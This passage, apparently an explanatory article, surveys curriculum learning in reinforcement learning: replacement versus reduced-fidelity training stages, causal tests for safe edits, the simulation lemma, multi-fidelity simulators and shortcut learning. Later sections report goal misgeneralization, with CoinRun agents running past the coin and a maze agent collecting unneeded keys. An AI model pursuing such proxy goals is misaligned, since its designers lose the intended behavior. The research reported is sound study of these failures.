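# Curriculum stages that replace the environment and stages that only lower its fidelity: which teach lasting shortcuts?

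## Two ways to make a training task easier

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of training stages, usually easier first, meant to prepare a learner for a harder target task, which is the full task it must perform in use. A designer can make an early stage easier by replacing the environment with a simpler one, as when a child plays a cut-down game on a small board before learning chess. Or the designer can keep the task and remove detail, for instance by blurring the pictures from a robot's camera. Either way, the learner can pick up a habit that works only during that stage. Anyone who trains a machine in one place and uses it in another has reason to care whether such habits survive later training, and whether simpler environments leave more of them behind than missing detail does.

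### Learning from reward

Much of the research on curricula concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A standard exercise is to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. The *state* is the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The *observation* is the information the learner receives about the state, which may be incomplete. The learner chooses an *action*, here a push to the left or right, and physics determines the *transition* to a new state. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. In one classic version, the only feedback is a penalty when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of the track. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

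Researchers model a training task as a Markov decision process: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′). Training adjusts the policy π(a | s) to increase the average total reward per episode. Two policies that earn the same average total in training are equally good by this measure, even if one would fail badly in another environment.

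Reward can also be scarce, and curricula are one remedy. A pole may not fall until hundreds of pushes after the mistake that caused it, and on a harder task a learner that starts out acting at random may never succeed.

### Where the idea came from

Animal trainers had long taught difficult behavior in graded steps, which psychologists call shaping. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto tried this on a simulated cart and pole. They counted failures before the system kept the pole up for 10,000 time steps, a little over three minutes. On a 2-meter track, learning from scratch took more than 250 failures, while starting on a 4.8-meter track and shortening it in three steps took 82 in all. For a pole ten times heavier, practicing first on the light pole cut failures on the heavy one from 86 to 20, but the practice took 68, so the total was slightly higher.

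Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named and formally defined the method in *Curriculum Learning*. In one experiment they trained a neural network to sort small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The first stage used only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the second used the general shapes. The network made the fewest errors when it spent half the training time on the first stage. A network that saw both sets mixed from the start did worse, so the extra examples alone do not explain the benefit.

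Their definition starts from the target's own distribution of examples, P(z), and gives each example z a weight W between 0 and 1. At step λ of the curriculum, training draws examples in proportion to W_λ(z)P(z). As λ rises from 0 to 1, no weight may decrease, the variety of examples must increase, and every weight must equal 1 at the end. Every early example could therefore also have come from the target task, just as a square is also a rectangle. An early stage leaves things out but teaches nothing false about the examples it includes. The omissions can still do harm, since a network trained only on special shapes, such as squares, did poorly on general ones, such as rectangles.

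Reinforcement learning dropped that restriction. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that range from reordering experience of the target task to creating new tasks, each with its own states, actions, transitions and rewards. Early tasks are useful only if something transfers to later ones. Often this is the policy itself, which becomes the starting point for the next stage and can carry over bad habits as well as skills. When an earlier task makes the learner worse at a later one, researchers call this negative transfer.

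Curricula do not always help. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) reports that an ordered series of six environments beat random series of six at every training budget tried. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, found that a curriculum helped on walking and humanoid tasks but gave no improvement over direct training on a navigation task. Comparisons like these score the final policy, so they would reveal a habit left over from an earlier stage only if the test happened to include a case where the habit matters.

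### What a stage changes

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts mismatches between a practice environment and the real one into four channels: observation, action, transition and reward. These mismatches produce what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation is used in the real setting. The gap is G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same performance measure taken in simulation and in reality. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the four channels to agents built on large language models, which act by calling software tools.

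| Channel | What it covers | How a robot simulator may differ from reality | How a language agent's practice environment may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the learner perceives | Sensors report everything, without noise | Requests come in clean English |
| Action | What the learner can do, and how finely | Movements are coarse and happen instantly | The tools are few and easy to tell apart |
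| Transition | What happens next | Friction or other dynamics are wrong | Every tool call succeeds at once |
| Reward | How the outcome counts | The score omits cases nobody foresaw | Only accuracy counts; delay and fees do not |

An early stage relates to the target task roughly as a simulator relates to reality, so the same channels can describe a curriculum. A *stand-in stage* replaces the target environment with a simpler one that has different rules, objects or rewards. These differences mainly affect transitions and reward. A *reduced-fidelity stage* keeps the target's rules and rewards but presents the task in less detail, for example with blurred images or coarser time steps.

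Quick Chess, which Narvekar and colleagues use as their opening illustration, is a series of stand-ins. The first game has a five-by-five board and only pawns. With no king to expose, a player could win for a long time by rushing every pawn forward. *Task Factorization in Curriculum Learning* (Mirsky, Shperberg and colleagues, 2022) uses a stand-in that looks much closer to its target. The agent had to walk past a field of lava to a goal, losing a little reward with each step. In the target task, every move had a 60% chance of being replaced by a random one. The first stage removed the randomness and kept the map, the goal and the scoring. Only the transitions differed, but that is enough to change the best route, because walking right beside the lava is safe only when the agent has perfect control. The curriculum still worked, while training directly on the target failed in two of five runs.

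In *FACTR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made policies less reliant on a shortcut by lowering the fidelity of their camera images. They taught robot arms to lift boxes and roll dough by imitating human demonstrations, blurring the images heavily early in training and then gradually sharpening them. The force readings and the movements to be copied stayed the same. Without the blur, the policies had tended to rely on vision and ignore force, so they did badly on unfamiliar objects.

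In *Curriculum Learning for Mesh-based simulations*, Garnier, Lannelongue and Hachem (2025) trained a network to predict fluid flow, first on coarse meshes and later on fine ones of about 300,000 points. The values on the coarse meshes came from the fine simulations, so the underlying flow was the same at every stage. Training time fell by up to half. The early stages took less computation but were not easier to learn, since prediction error during training was higher on the coarser meshes.

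Neither of those examples involves reinforcement learning, but *Actor-Critic with variable time discretization via sustained actions* (Łyskawa and Wawrzyński, 2023) does. Its simulated walking robots begin training with coarse time steps and move gradually to fine ones. The robot's body and the physics do not change. But coarse steps also restrict what the learner can do, because it must hold each action for longer and cannot make quick corrections.

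The difference between the two kinds of stage is therefore one of degree, and a simulator in *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) falls close to the boundary. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues trained four-legged robots to find their way through scanned buildings. In the simpler setting, the policy chose a speed and direction once a second, and the software moved the robot's body straight to the resulting position without simulating its legs. In the fuller setting, a controller turned the same commands into forces at the joints, and the simulator computed contact with the ground 240 times a second. Both settings used the same rooms, kind of camera image and goal. The simpler setting leaves out detail for a policy that decides only where to go, but it changes the rules for a robot that has to walk there, because the simulated body never stumbles or lags behind its commands. The results don't settle which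 kind of stage it is. Training in the simpler setting transferred better to a real robot, while *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) found the reverse for an abstract robot-soccer simulator.

The literature's use of "low-fidelity" doesn't distinguish stages that replace the environment from stages that only lower its fidelity. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) defines a low-fidelity environment as one that shares the target's states and actions but may differ in its transitions and rewards, a definition that covers many replacement environments. *ACuTE* (Shukla, Thierauf and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a grid world that represents a robot's crafting task. Its method transfers only the order of the lessons. The robot's policy starts from scratch in a realistic simulator,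 so it can't retain behavior learned in the grid world.

### From shortcut to failure

A *shortcut* is a rule that earns full marks in training by relying on something that does not hold in the target task. *Persistence* is its survival through later training stages into deployment. For example, in their 1985 cart experiments, Selfridge and colleagues made the push stronger in one direction than the other, a rough imitation of a tilted track. The system learned to balance the pole, but a policy trained on one tilt did not work well on the opposite one. While the tilt stayed fixed, a rule fitted to that tilt and a general rule for balancing scored the same. Reversing the tilt created a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the shortcut and the intended behavior lead to different results that training can use to separate them. After several reversals, the system could balance the pole on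 both tilts.

For the worry about easy stages to be right in a given case, four things must all be true:

1. The stage permits a shortcut.
2. The learner takes it.
3. Later stages leave it in place.
4. Deployment exposes it.

The main argument against stand-ins is that they can make a wrong decision right. Perfect control, for example, makes walking along the lava the right choice, so the learner earns reward for practicing what would be a mistake in the target task. Removing detail cannot do this as directly. The learner cannot rely on a feature it does not receive, but it can still rely on those that remain. If blurring makes two objects look alike except for their color, the learner tells them apart by color. Both kinds of stage can be checked for whether decisions that are right there stay right in the target task, and for some simplifications there is a formal test of this.

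Learners don't always take an available shortcut, since they may find the intended rule first or find the shortcut harder to learn. But they are known to favor simple rules, and *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people adopt such a rule and whether they later give it up. In the study, 207 people sorted drawings of bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the wrong answer for two. One group began with only the six. In the second of five blocks, when exceptions had started to appear, 87.5% of that group followed the single-feature rule. By the final test, 22.2% still did, and 65.3% had mastered the exceptions. Although its first stage had all but forced the shortcut on them, fewer people in this group used it at the end than in the group that saw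 all eight bugs mixed from the start, where 30.2% followed the single-feature rule and 44.4% had mastered the exceptions.

That result depends on what came afterward. Exceptions made up half the trials in the last block, so people saw many distinguishing situations. When Rubruck and colleagues reversed the order and withdrew the exceptions, 56.9% of people finished with the single-feature rule. The conditions ranked the same way for small neural networks trained on the same sequences. In the networks, a feature discarded early produces almost no activity, so later errors send only a weak signal to bring it back. This suggests how a shortcut could become hard to remove.

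Mirsky and colleagues found that an early training stage in a maze of rooms taught the agent to avoid lava entirely, and its score on the full task, which required getting past the lava, fell. Later stages put the agent in front of the lava with the goal on the other side, and it learned to cross.

A shortcut that survives may never matter if its weakness does not come up in use. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a case where the weakness showed immediately. A controller trained in simulation to swing a pole upright did so by slamming the cart back and forth at full force, which damaged a plastic wheel on the real machine. A second controller, trained in much the same way to keep the pole balanced, worked on the hardware without special measures.

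A direct test would give matched learners either a stand-in stage or a reduced-fidelity stage, train both groups on the same target, and then test them in distinguishing situations. Four searches of the preprint literature found no such comparison. The nearest is *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which trained robot policies in simulators with poorer rendering or with distorted gravity, friction and bounce, and found that better rendering helped real-world success more than better physics. But the policies transferred directly from the simulator, with no later training stage that might have corrected the damage. There is also no common scale for equating a loss of visual detail with an error in gravity, so anyone designing a comparison would have to justify how much of each to use. The answer therefore has to come from partial evidence, most of which covers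 only one link or one kind of stage at a time.

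## When a simplified stage preserves the right decisions

A simplified stage is safe if every decision that is right in it is also right in the target task. The lava stage, which gives the agent perfect control, does not meet this standard. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) provides a way to check this for some simplifications. A designer can run the check before training, knowing only which variables in the task affect which others.

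### The painted box

The main example is a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a goal. At every time step, the game draws a hidden variable U, which is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. U determines the box's color and the reward for pushing it into the goal. The box is yellow and earns 10 points when U is 0, and is blue and loses 10 points when U is 1. Every other action loses 0.1 points.

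The agent sees the color but not U. In the target task, the color always matches U, so the agent needs only the color. The best policy is to bring the box next to the goal, wait for it to turn yellow, and push. The wait lasts three steps on average, so the agent gives up about 0.3 points to collect 10.

Suppose the designer makes an easier stage by painting the box permanently yellow. U still changes from step to step and still sets the reward, but the agent can no longer see any sign of it. Pushing the box into the goal is now worth, on average,

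1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−10) = −5.

So the agent learns never to push, even when the box is yellow and next to the goal, which is exactly when it should push in the target task. (If a push ends the episode, refusing is better only while fewer than 50 steps remain, since waiting 50 steps also loses 5 points.) Yellow was only ever a sign of U, and the paint broke that connection, so the stage doesn't teach the agent that yellow boxes are good, even though a designer might have expected it to.

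Changing the starting positions does not cause this harm. If the box starts next to the goal, its color still depends on U, and pushing it is still worth 10 when it is yellow and −10 when it is blue. The agent practices the right decision and reaches it sooner.

### A test for safe edits

The test uses a causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the Sokoban diagram, every time step has nodes for the agent's location, the box's location, the box's color, the action and the reward. The hidden variable U affects both the color and the reward. To represent a simplified stage, the designer adds a node called an *edit indicator*, with an arrow to every variable that the stage directly changes. For the painted box, the arrows go to the color at each step. For new starting positions, they go to the first locations of the agent and the box.

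An edit is safe for the action X_i, taken at step i, if

τ ⊥ Y ∩ De(X_i) | X_i, S_i.

Here τ is the edit indicator, S_i is what the agent observes at step i, and Y ∩ De(X_i) is the set of rewards that the action can affect. ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Once you know what the agent sees and does, learning whether someone edited the stage must not change your prediction of those rewards. Li and colleagues proved that when this holds, the best decision at that step is the same in both tasks, in every situation that the best policies reach in both.

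The painted box fails the test because, when the agent is about to push a yellow box into the goal, the expected reward is 10 in the original game and −5 in the edited one. Changing the starting positions passes because, once the current locations and color are known, where the box began adds nothing relevant about the future. A designer can get both results from the arrows in the diagram using a standard procedure, without knowing the probabilities or the size of the rewards.

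If a stage passes the test, the decision learned there is guaranteed to carry over to the target task, but a stage that fails isn't necessarily harmful. For example, painting the box blue also fails the test, but a push is again worth −5, so the agent learns not to push a blue box, which happens to be correct in the target task.

The lava stage fails for a different reason. Removing the random moves changes which positions the agent will reach, and therefore its future rewards, even though the agent sees exactly where it is now. Li and colleagues write in the appendix that all state variables are safe to edit if the agent can observe everything that affects the reward. By their own condition, this holds for edits to the situation in which the agent makes a decision, but not for edits to the rules that determine what happens next.

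A curriculum can be bad even if each of its stages teaches the right rule for some decisions. Li and colleagues give an example with two decisions, where the best policy earns 0.95 on average. One stage teaches the right rule for the first decision but rewards the wrong rule for the second, and another stage does the reverse, so the agent loses one good rule as it gains the other. Its expected reward in the target task is 0.55 after one stage and 0.5 after both, and alternating between the stages doesn't help. The remedy is to make each new stage safe for all the decisions that earlier stages covered, as well as any new ones. In Sokoban, the designer can do this by starting the box beside the goal and moving it further back in later stages, so that the agent learns the last moves first and keeps practicing them.

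### What curriculum generators did

In many curricula, software picks the next practice task, for example according to how fast the agent is improving. Li and colleagues tested four such generators: ALP-GMM, PLR, Goal-GAN and Currot. The agents learned from small color images. In Sokoban, the generators could change the starting positions of the agent and the box and fix the box's color. In a second game, Button Maze, the agent has to press a button before stepping on a goal. Until the agent presses the button, the goal blinks red and green at random, and stepping on it earns a reward only 20% of the time. In this game, the generators could change the agent's starting position and fix the goal's color.

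With all four generators, the agents failed to learn either game and did worse than agents trained directly on the target task. Li and colleagues then used the test to filter out the color edits and ran the same generators again. The agents learned both games and outperformed those trained directly. The pattern was the same in a third game, a version of Button Maze with continuous movement.

The unfiltered generators chose harmful tasks most of the time. Li and colleagues counted the share of practice tasks that failed the test:

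| Generator | Sokoban | Button Maze | Continuous Button Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 68% | 88% | 86% |
| PLR | 69% | 87% | 84% |
| Goal-GAN | 66% | 90% | 81% |
| Currot | 68% | 89% | 48% |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a margin of 32 points either way.

About a third of the Sokoban tasks therefore kept the true colors, but they didn't correct the mistake. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why. Suppose 68% of tasks fix the color, half of them to yellow. At a random moment, the agent then faces a painted yellow box 34% of the time and a genuinely yellow one 8% of the time, a quarter of the remaining 32%. Pushing a yellow box is therefore worth (0.34 × (−5) + 0.08 × 10) / 0.42, or about −2.1, on average. An agent that decides from a single image can't tell the two kinds of box apart, so it should still refuse to push. On these assumptions, pushing becomes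 worthwhile only when fewer than half of the tasks have a fixed color.

Li and colleagues built all three games around a hidden cause, so the results show that a stand-in stage can do this kind of damage but not how often ordinary ones do. The test also requires a correct causal diagram, which designers can easily draw for a game they wrote themselves, but they may not know every hidden cause in a task such as driving.

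### Removing the color instead

A reduced-fidelity stage can produce the same failure. Li and colleagues did not test one, so this calculation extends their example. Suppose the rules of the game stay the same, so that U still sets both the color and the reward, but the agent sees the scene in black and white, with yellow and blue as the same shade of grey. The agent sees a grey box next to the goal. With probability 1/4 the box is yellow and a push earns 10, and with probability 3/4 it is blue and a push loses 10. The average reward for a push is again −5, so the agent learns never to push.

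| Stage | What the agent sees | Average reward for pushing | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | Yellow or blue box | 10 on yellow, −10 on blue | Push only when yellow |
| Box starts near the goal | Yellow or blue box | 10 on yellow, −10 on blue | Push only when yellow |
| Box painted yellow | Yellow box | −5 | Never push |
| Color removed from the image | Grey box | −5 | Never push |
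| Outlines blurred, color kept | Fuzzy yellow or blue box | 10 on yellow, −10 on blue | Push only when yellow |

In this game, either kind of stage can be harmful or harmless, depending on whether the agent can still see what it needs to make the right decision. Which mistake the agent learns depends on the odds. If the box were really yellow three quarters of the time, pushing without knowing the color would be worth 5, and both the painted stage and the grey one would teach the agent to push every time, including when it should not.

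In the painted stage, the agent learns the wrong response to a picture that it will see again in the target task, whereas in the grey stage it learns a response to a picture that never appears in the target task. How long either version of the "never push" rule lasts once the color returns depends on later training.

### Merging situations

The grey image is a case of what researchers call *state abstraction*: treating several different situations as one. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, describe it with a function φ that assigns each detailed state to a simplified one. The reward for an action in the simplified state is a weighted average of its rewards in the states that φ merges:

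R_A(s, a) = Σ ω(g) R_G(g, a),

where the sum runs over the merged states g and the weights ω(g) add up to 1. In the grey Sokoban stage, φ merges "yellow box" with "blue box", the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the average reward for pushing is −5.

The averaging gives simplified stages a limited advantage over stand-in stages. If the weights match how often each state comes up in the target task, the agent learns the best response for someone who can't tell the merged states apart. For example, "never push" is the right policy for a color-blind player of the full game. A stand-in stage doesn't guarantee this, because its rewards need not be an average of rewards in the target task. The agent that practices beside the lava learns a route that would be a mistake in the target task even for someone with no more information than it has.

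Merging costs nothing when the difference between the states doesn't matter. The usual measure is the action value Q*(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterward. The total uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one. If two states have the same action values, merging them loses nothing. Abel and colleagues extended this to states that are only nearly alike. With rewards between 0 and 1, if the action values of merged states never differ by more than ε, then using the simplified policy in the full task loses at most

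2ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If ε is 0.005, the loss is at most 1. If ε reaches 0.05, the bound equals the maximum of 10 and gives no information. In Sokoban, yellow and blue have rewards at opposite ends of the scale, so merging them makes ε far too large for the bound to be useful.

A robot experiment shows what can go wrong when a simulator merges states that need different actions. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, trained policies for a small two-legged robot in a simulator that represented it as a dot with only a position and a velocity. A robot standing firmly and one about to tip over after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity, so the policy could not tell them apart. The policies got through a maze in only 27% of trials when used directly on the real robot. They tended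 to cut corners too closely, which had been harmless in the simulator.

Deng and colleagues raised the success rate to 73% by using some real-world data to correct the simulator and by giving the policy a summary of what had happened so far. The history helps because a recent sharp turn is a sign that the robot may be unsteady. But it doesn't explain the whole gain, since a simpler correction method that also used history reached only 53%. Memory can recover a missing detail only if the past contains some trace of it, so it would be useless in the grey Sokoban stage, where the game draws a new U at every step.

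How much the simulator left out also mattered. In a separate simulated test, a humanoid fell within 63 time steps under policies transferred without correction from the crudest simulator, which treated its upper body as one rigid block. Modeling the full body narrowed the gap for every method.

### When the rewards and rules are slightly wrong

Most stand-in stages get rewards or transitions somewhat wrong, and the *simulation lemma* limits how much this can matter. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in research on how agents explore. Take one policy and run it in two environments that have the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between them. Let ε_T be the largest difference in transitions, found by adding up the differences in the probability of each possible next state. Half of ε_T is then the share of probability that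 the simplified environment puts in the wrong place. If V is the policy's expected total in the target and V̂ is its total in the simplified version, then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Suppose γ = 0.9, the rewards are off by at most 0.01, and the simplified environment misplaces 1% of the probability, so that ε_T = 0.02. The reward error contributes at most 0.1 and the transition error at most 0.9, for a total of at most 1 point out of a possible 10. The transition error counts for nine times as much because a wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong place for the rest of the episode, while a wrong reward affects only one step.

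Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the classic formula overstates the danger. Its usual proof lets the two environments drift apart by the same amount at every step, until they differ by more than 100%. In fact, the overlap between them shrinks by at most a fixed fraction each time. With 1% misplaced per step, at least 90% of the overlap remains after 10 steps and 36% after 100. Their replacement is

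|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which gives 0.92 in the example instead of 1. No smaller bound is possible, because they constructed a pair of environments that differ by exactly this much. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the other, the state pays slightly less, and at each step there is a small chance of falling into a second state that pays nothing.

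In a curriculum, the agent adopts whichever policy looks best in the simplified stage. That stage may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the chosen one. Each error can be as large as the bound, so the loss can reach twice the bound, or 1.83 points in the example.

These guarantees weaken quickly in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100 points, but by Lobel and Parr's formula the same 1% errors could lose it 100.5, so the formula guarantees nothing. The lemma also gives no useful guarantee for the painted box, because the paint changes the expected reward for pushing a yellow box by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

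The lemma assumes the worst-case error in every state, but a simulator can be badly wrong about states the agent never visits. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the transition error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simplified environment. This helps only partly, because training draws the policy toward high rewards, including any that exist only because of simulator errors in the agent's favor, as at the edge of the lava.

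Some tasks are also more forgiving of simulator errors than others. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for environments without randomness in which the effect of a transition error depends on how sharply the reward and the next state change with the current state and action, and how sharply the policy reacts to a change in state. With γ = 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 1 and a next-state sensitivity of 0.5, the bound multiplies a transition error by about 16 if the policy always takes the same action, and by 180 if its actions change as much as the state does. A small error in a simulator can therefore be harmless for a steady policy but serious for one that reacts sharply to changes in state. It can also be serious near a cliff, where a slight change of position makes a large difference to the reward.

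### Simulators that err on the side of optimism

The results so far treat errors in either direction alike. Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, treat them very differently. In their method, called *multi-fidelity reinforcement learning*, an agent has a series of simulators, from cheap and crude to expensive and accurate, with the real world at the end. It does as much of its learning as possible at the cheap end. For this to work, a cheap simulator must never undervalue an action by more than a set tolerance β:

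Q*_accurate(s, a) − Q*_cheap(s, a) ≤ β for every state s and action a.

A simulator that breaks this rule gets a fidelity score of minus infinity, however accurate it is otherwise. Overvaluing actions lowers the score but leaves the simulator usable.

The agent tries whatever looks best, so if the simplified simulator makes an action look too good, the agent will try it in the more accurate one and discover the mistake. If the simulator makes a good action look bad, the agent may never try it and never find out. By this standard, both the painted and the grey Sokoban stages are unacceptable. They value pushing a yellow box at −5 when it is really worth 10, so accepting them would require a tolerance of at least 15. The lava stage's worst mistake is to make a dangerous route look good, which is the safer kind of error.

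Cutler and colleagues illustrate the correction with a choice among five actions. Four of them give a reward of 0.8 in the least accurate simulator, but only two of those still do in a more accurate one. In the real task, those two give only 0.4, and the best actions give 0.6. An agent that learned only in the real task needed 100 trials there. One that started in the simulators and moved up without ever going back needed 80, and one that could also return to a less accurate simulator with what it had learned needed 60.

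Another experiment used a navigation task with a puddle that the agent should walk around. The middle simulator had a gap in the puddle, so the best route there led straight through it. At first this shortcut made the agent worse at the real task. But when it ran into the full puddle, it took that information back to the simulator and found a way around. It needed fewer than half as many steps in the real task as an agent that could only move from less realistic stages to more realistic ones. That agent took almost as long as one with no simulators.

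In an experiment with a radio-controlled car, the crudest simulator had the car follow any planned path perfectly, and a better one modeled wheel slip. The method needed 35% fewer samples from the real car than one-way transfer to find a fast route, averaged over three runs. The crudest simulator also had no variable for how fast the car was rotating, which effectively set the rotation to zero. Cutler and colleagues note that filling in missing variables with default values can make actions look worse than they are, which is the more dangerous kind of error, and that the tolerance then has to be larger.

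These results depend on how the agent uses the low-fidelity simulator. It carries over estimates of how good each action could be, rather than a policy as in an ordinary curriculum, and it keeps testing the actions that look promising. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) relies on the simulator even less. Its method estimates action values from the accurate environment and uses correlated data from the simulator only to reduce random noise in those estimates, so the simulator's errors don't bias them.

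All of this requires some access to the accurate environment. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) considers an agent that has none during training, only simulators of varying quality and a fixed set of records from the real task. The agent can't test a doubtful action in the real task, so if the simulators make a good action look bad, only the records can correct the mistake, and only if they include that action.

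## How a learner comes to prefer the shortcut

A stage can reward the right decision every time and still teach the wrong rule. This happens when two rules lead to the same actions in every training situation, so the reward favors neither. Which rule the learner picks up then depends on other things, such as how easy each is to learn.

### Several rules that fit the same examples

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". In the simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most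 people would use shape, but the network used position. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing.

The usual test would have missed this, because researchers normally set aside some of their examples at random and test the network on those, and these examples contain the same coincidences as the rest. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help either. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, a network can do well on thousands of new photographs by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach.

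What counts as easy depends on the learner. In the star-and-moon network, every pixel had its own connections, so white in the top right corner could count directly as evidence for a star. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. But standard convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, and one classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a general tendency of networks to learn easy features instead of the features that make up the object when the easy ones are enough to classify the images correctly.

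### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example in reinforcement learning uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. Software generates the levels, so the agent can't memorize a route.

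In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers now call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

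In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that ignored the screen and kept moving right, sometimes jumping. This small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from any attempt to reach the coin. An agent trained to seek the coin with their company's own method, which the paper promotes, got it in 71.70% of levels, so the standard agent was missing coins that it could have collected.

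Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked this more directly in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it must have been hitting most of its coins by accident.

Even "reach the end of the level" only partly describes what the agent learned. Agents of this kind have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. Koch and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept moving right and passed through in all 114 cases. The coin, the wall and the rightward direction had always gone together in training, and the two parts learned different substitutes for the coin, with the critic valuing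 the wall and the actor moving right.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The higher the percentage, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. Agents trained at 2% ran past it about a third as often as agents trained at 0%.

The moved coins don't have to be far from their usual place. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents then went for coins anywhere in the level. A designer can therefore keep an early stage simple without fixing the coin to one spot.

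Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a substitute goal if that goal is simpler or easier to predict than the real one, or gives more frequent feedback. They illustrate the effect of more frequent feedback with a maze in which the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

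### A thousand agents and a yellow line

In another of these experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem, apparently preferring color to shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

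An initial experiment used 100 agents that had the same training except for the *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it sees. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

The likely explanation is that images store color in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line by looking at only the red channel or only the green one. A green line hardly shows up in the red channel, so agents that rely on red go to the yellow gem. Agents that rely on green can see both objects and seem to prefer the line.

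To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the color channel explains much but not all of the apparent preference for color. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

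Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A single agent's shortcut may therefore reflect its random seed rather than its training stage, so comparing two kinds of stage would require many runs of each.

### Habits that create their own evidence

In CoinRun and the mazes, the designers built the coincidence into the levels. An agent can also create one through its own routine in an environment that never changes. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*.

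The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then walks to the far end of the maze and has to choose the exit of the same color. It gains 1 point for the right exit, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The agent always knows its location, but it has to remember the signal.

Early in training, the agent wanders, and its location is only weakly related to the signal. Then it starts consistently taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, being on the upper path always means the signal was green. The agent can forget the signal and go by its location without losing any reward.

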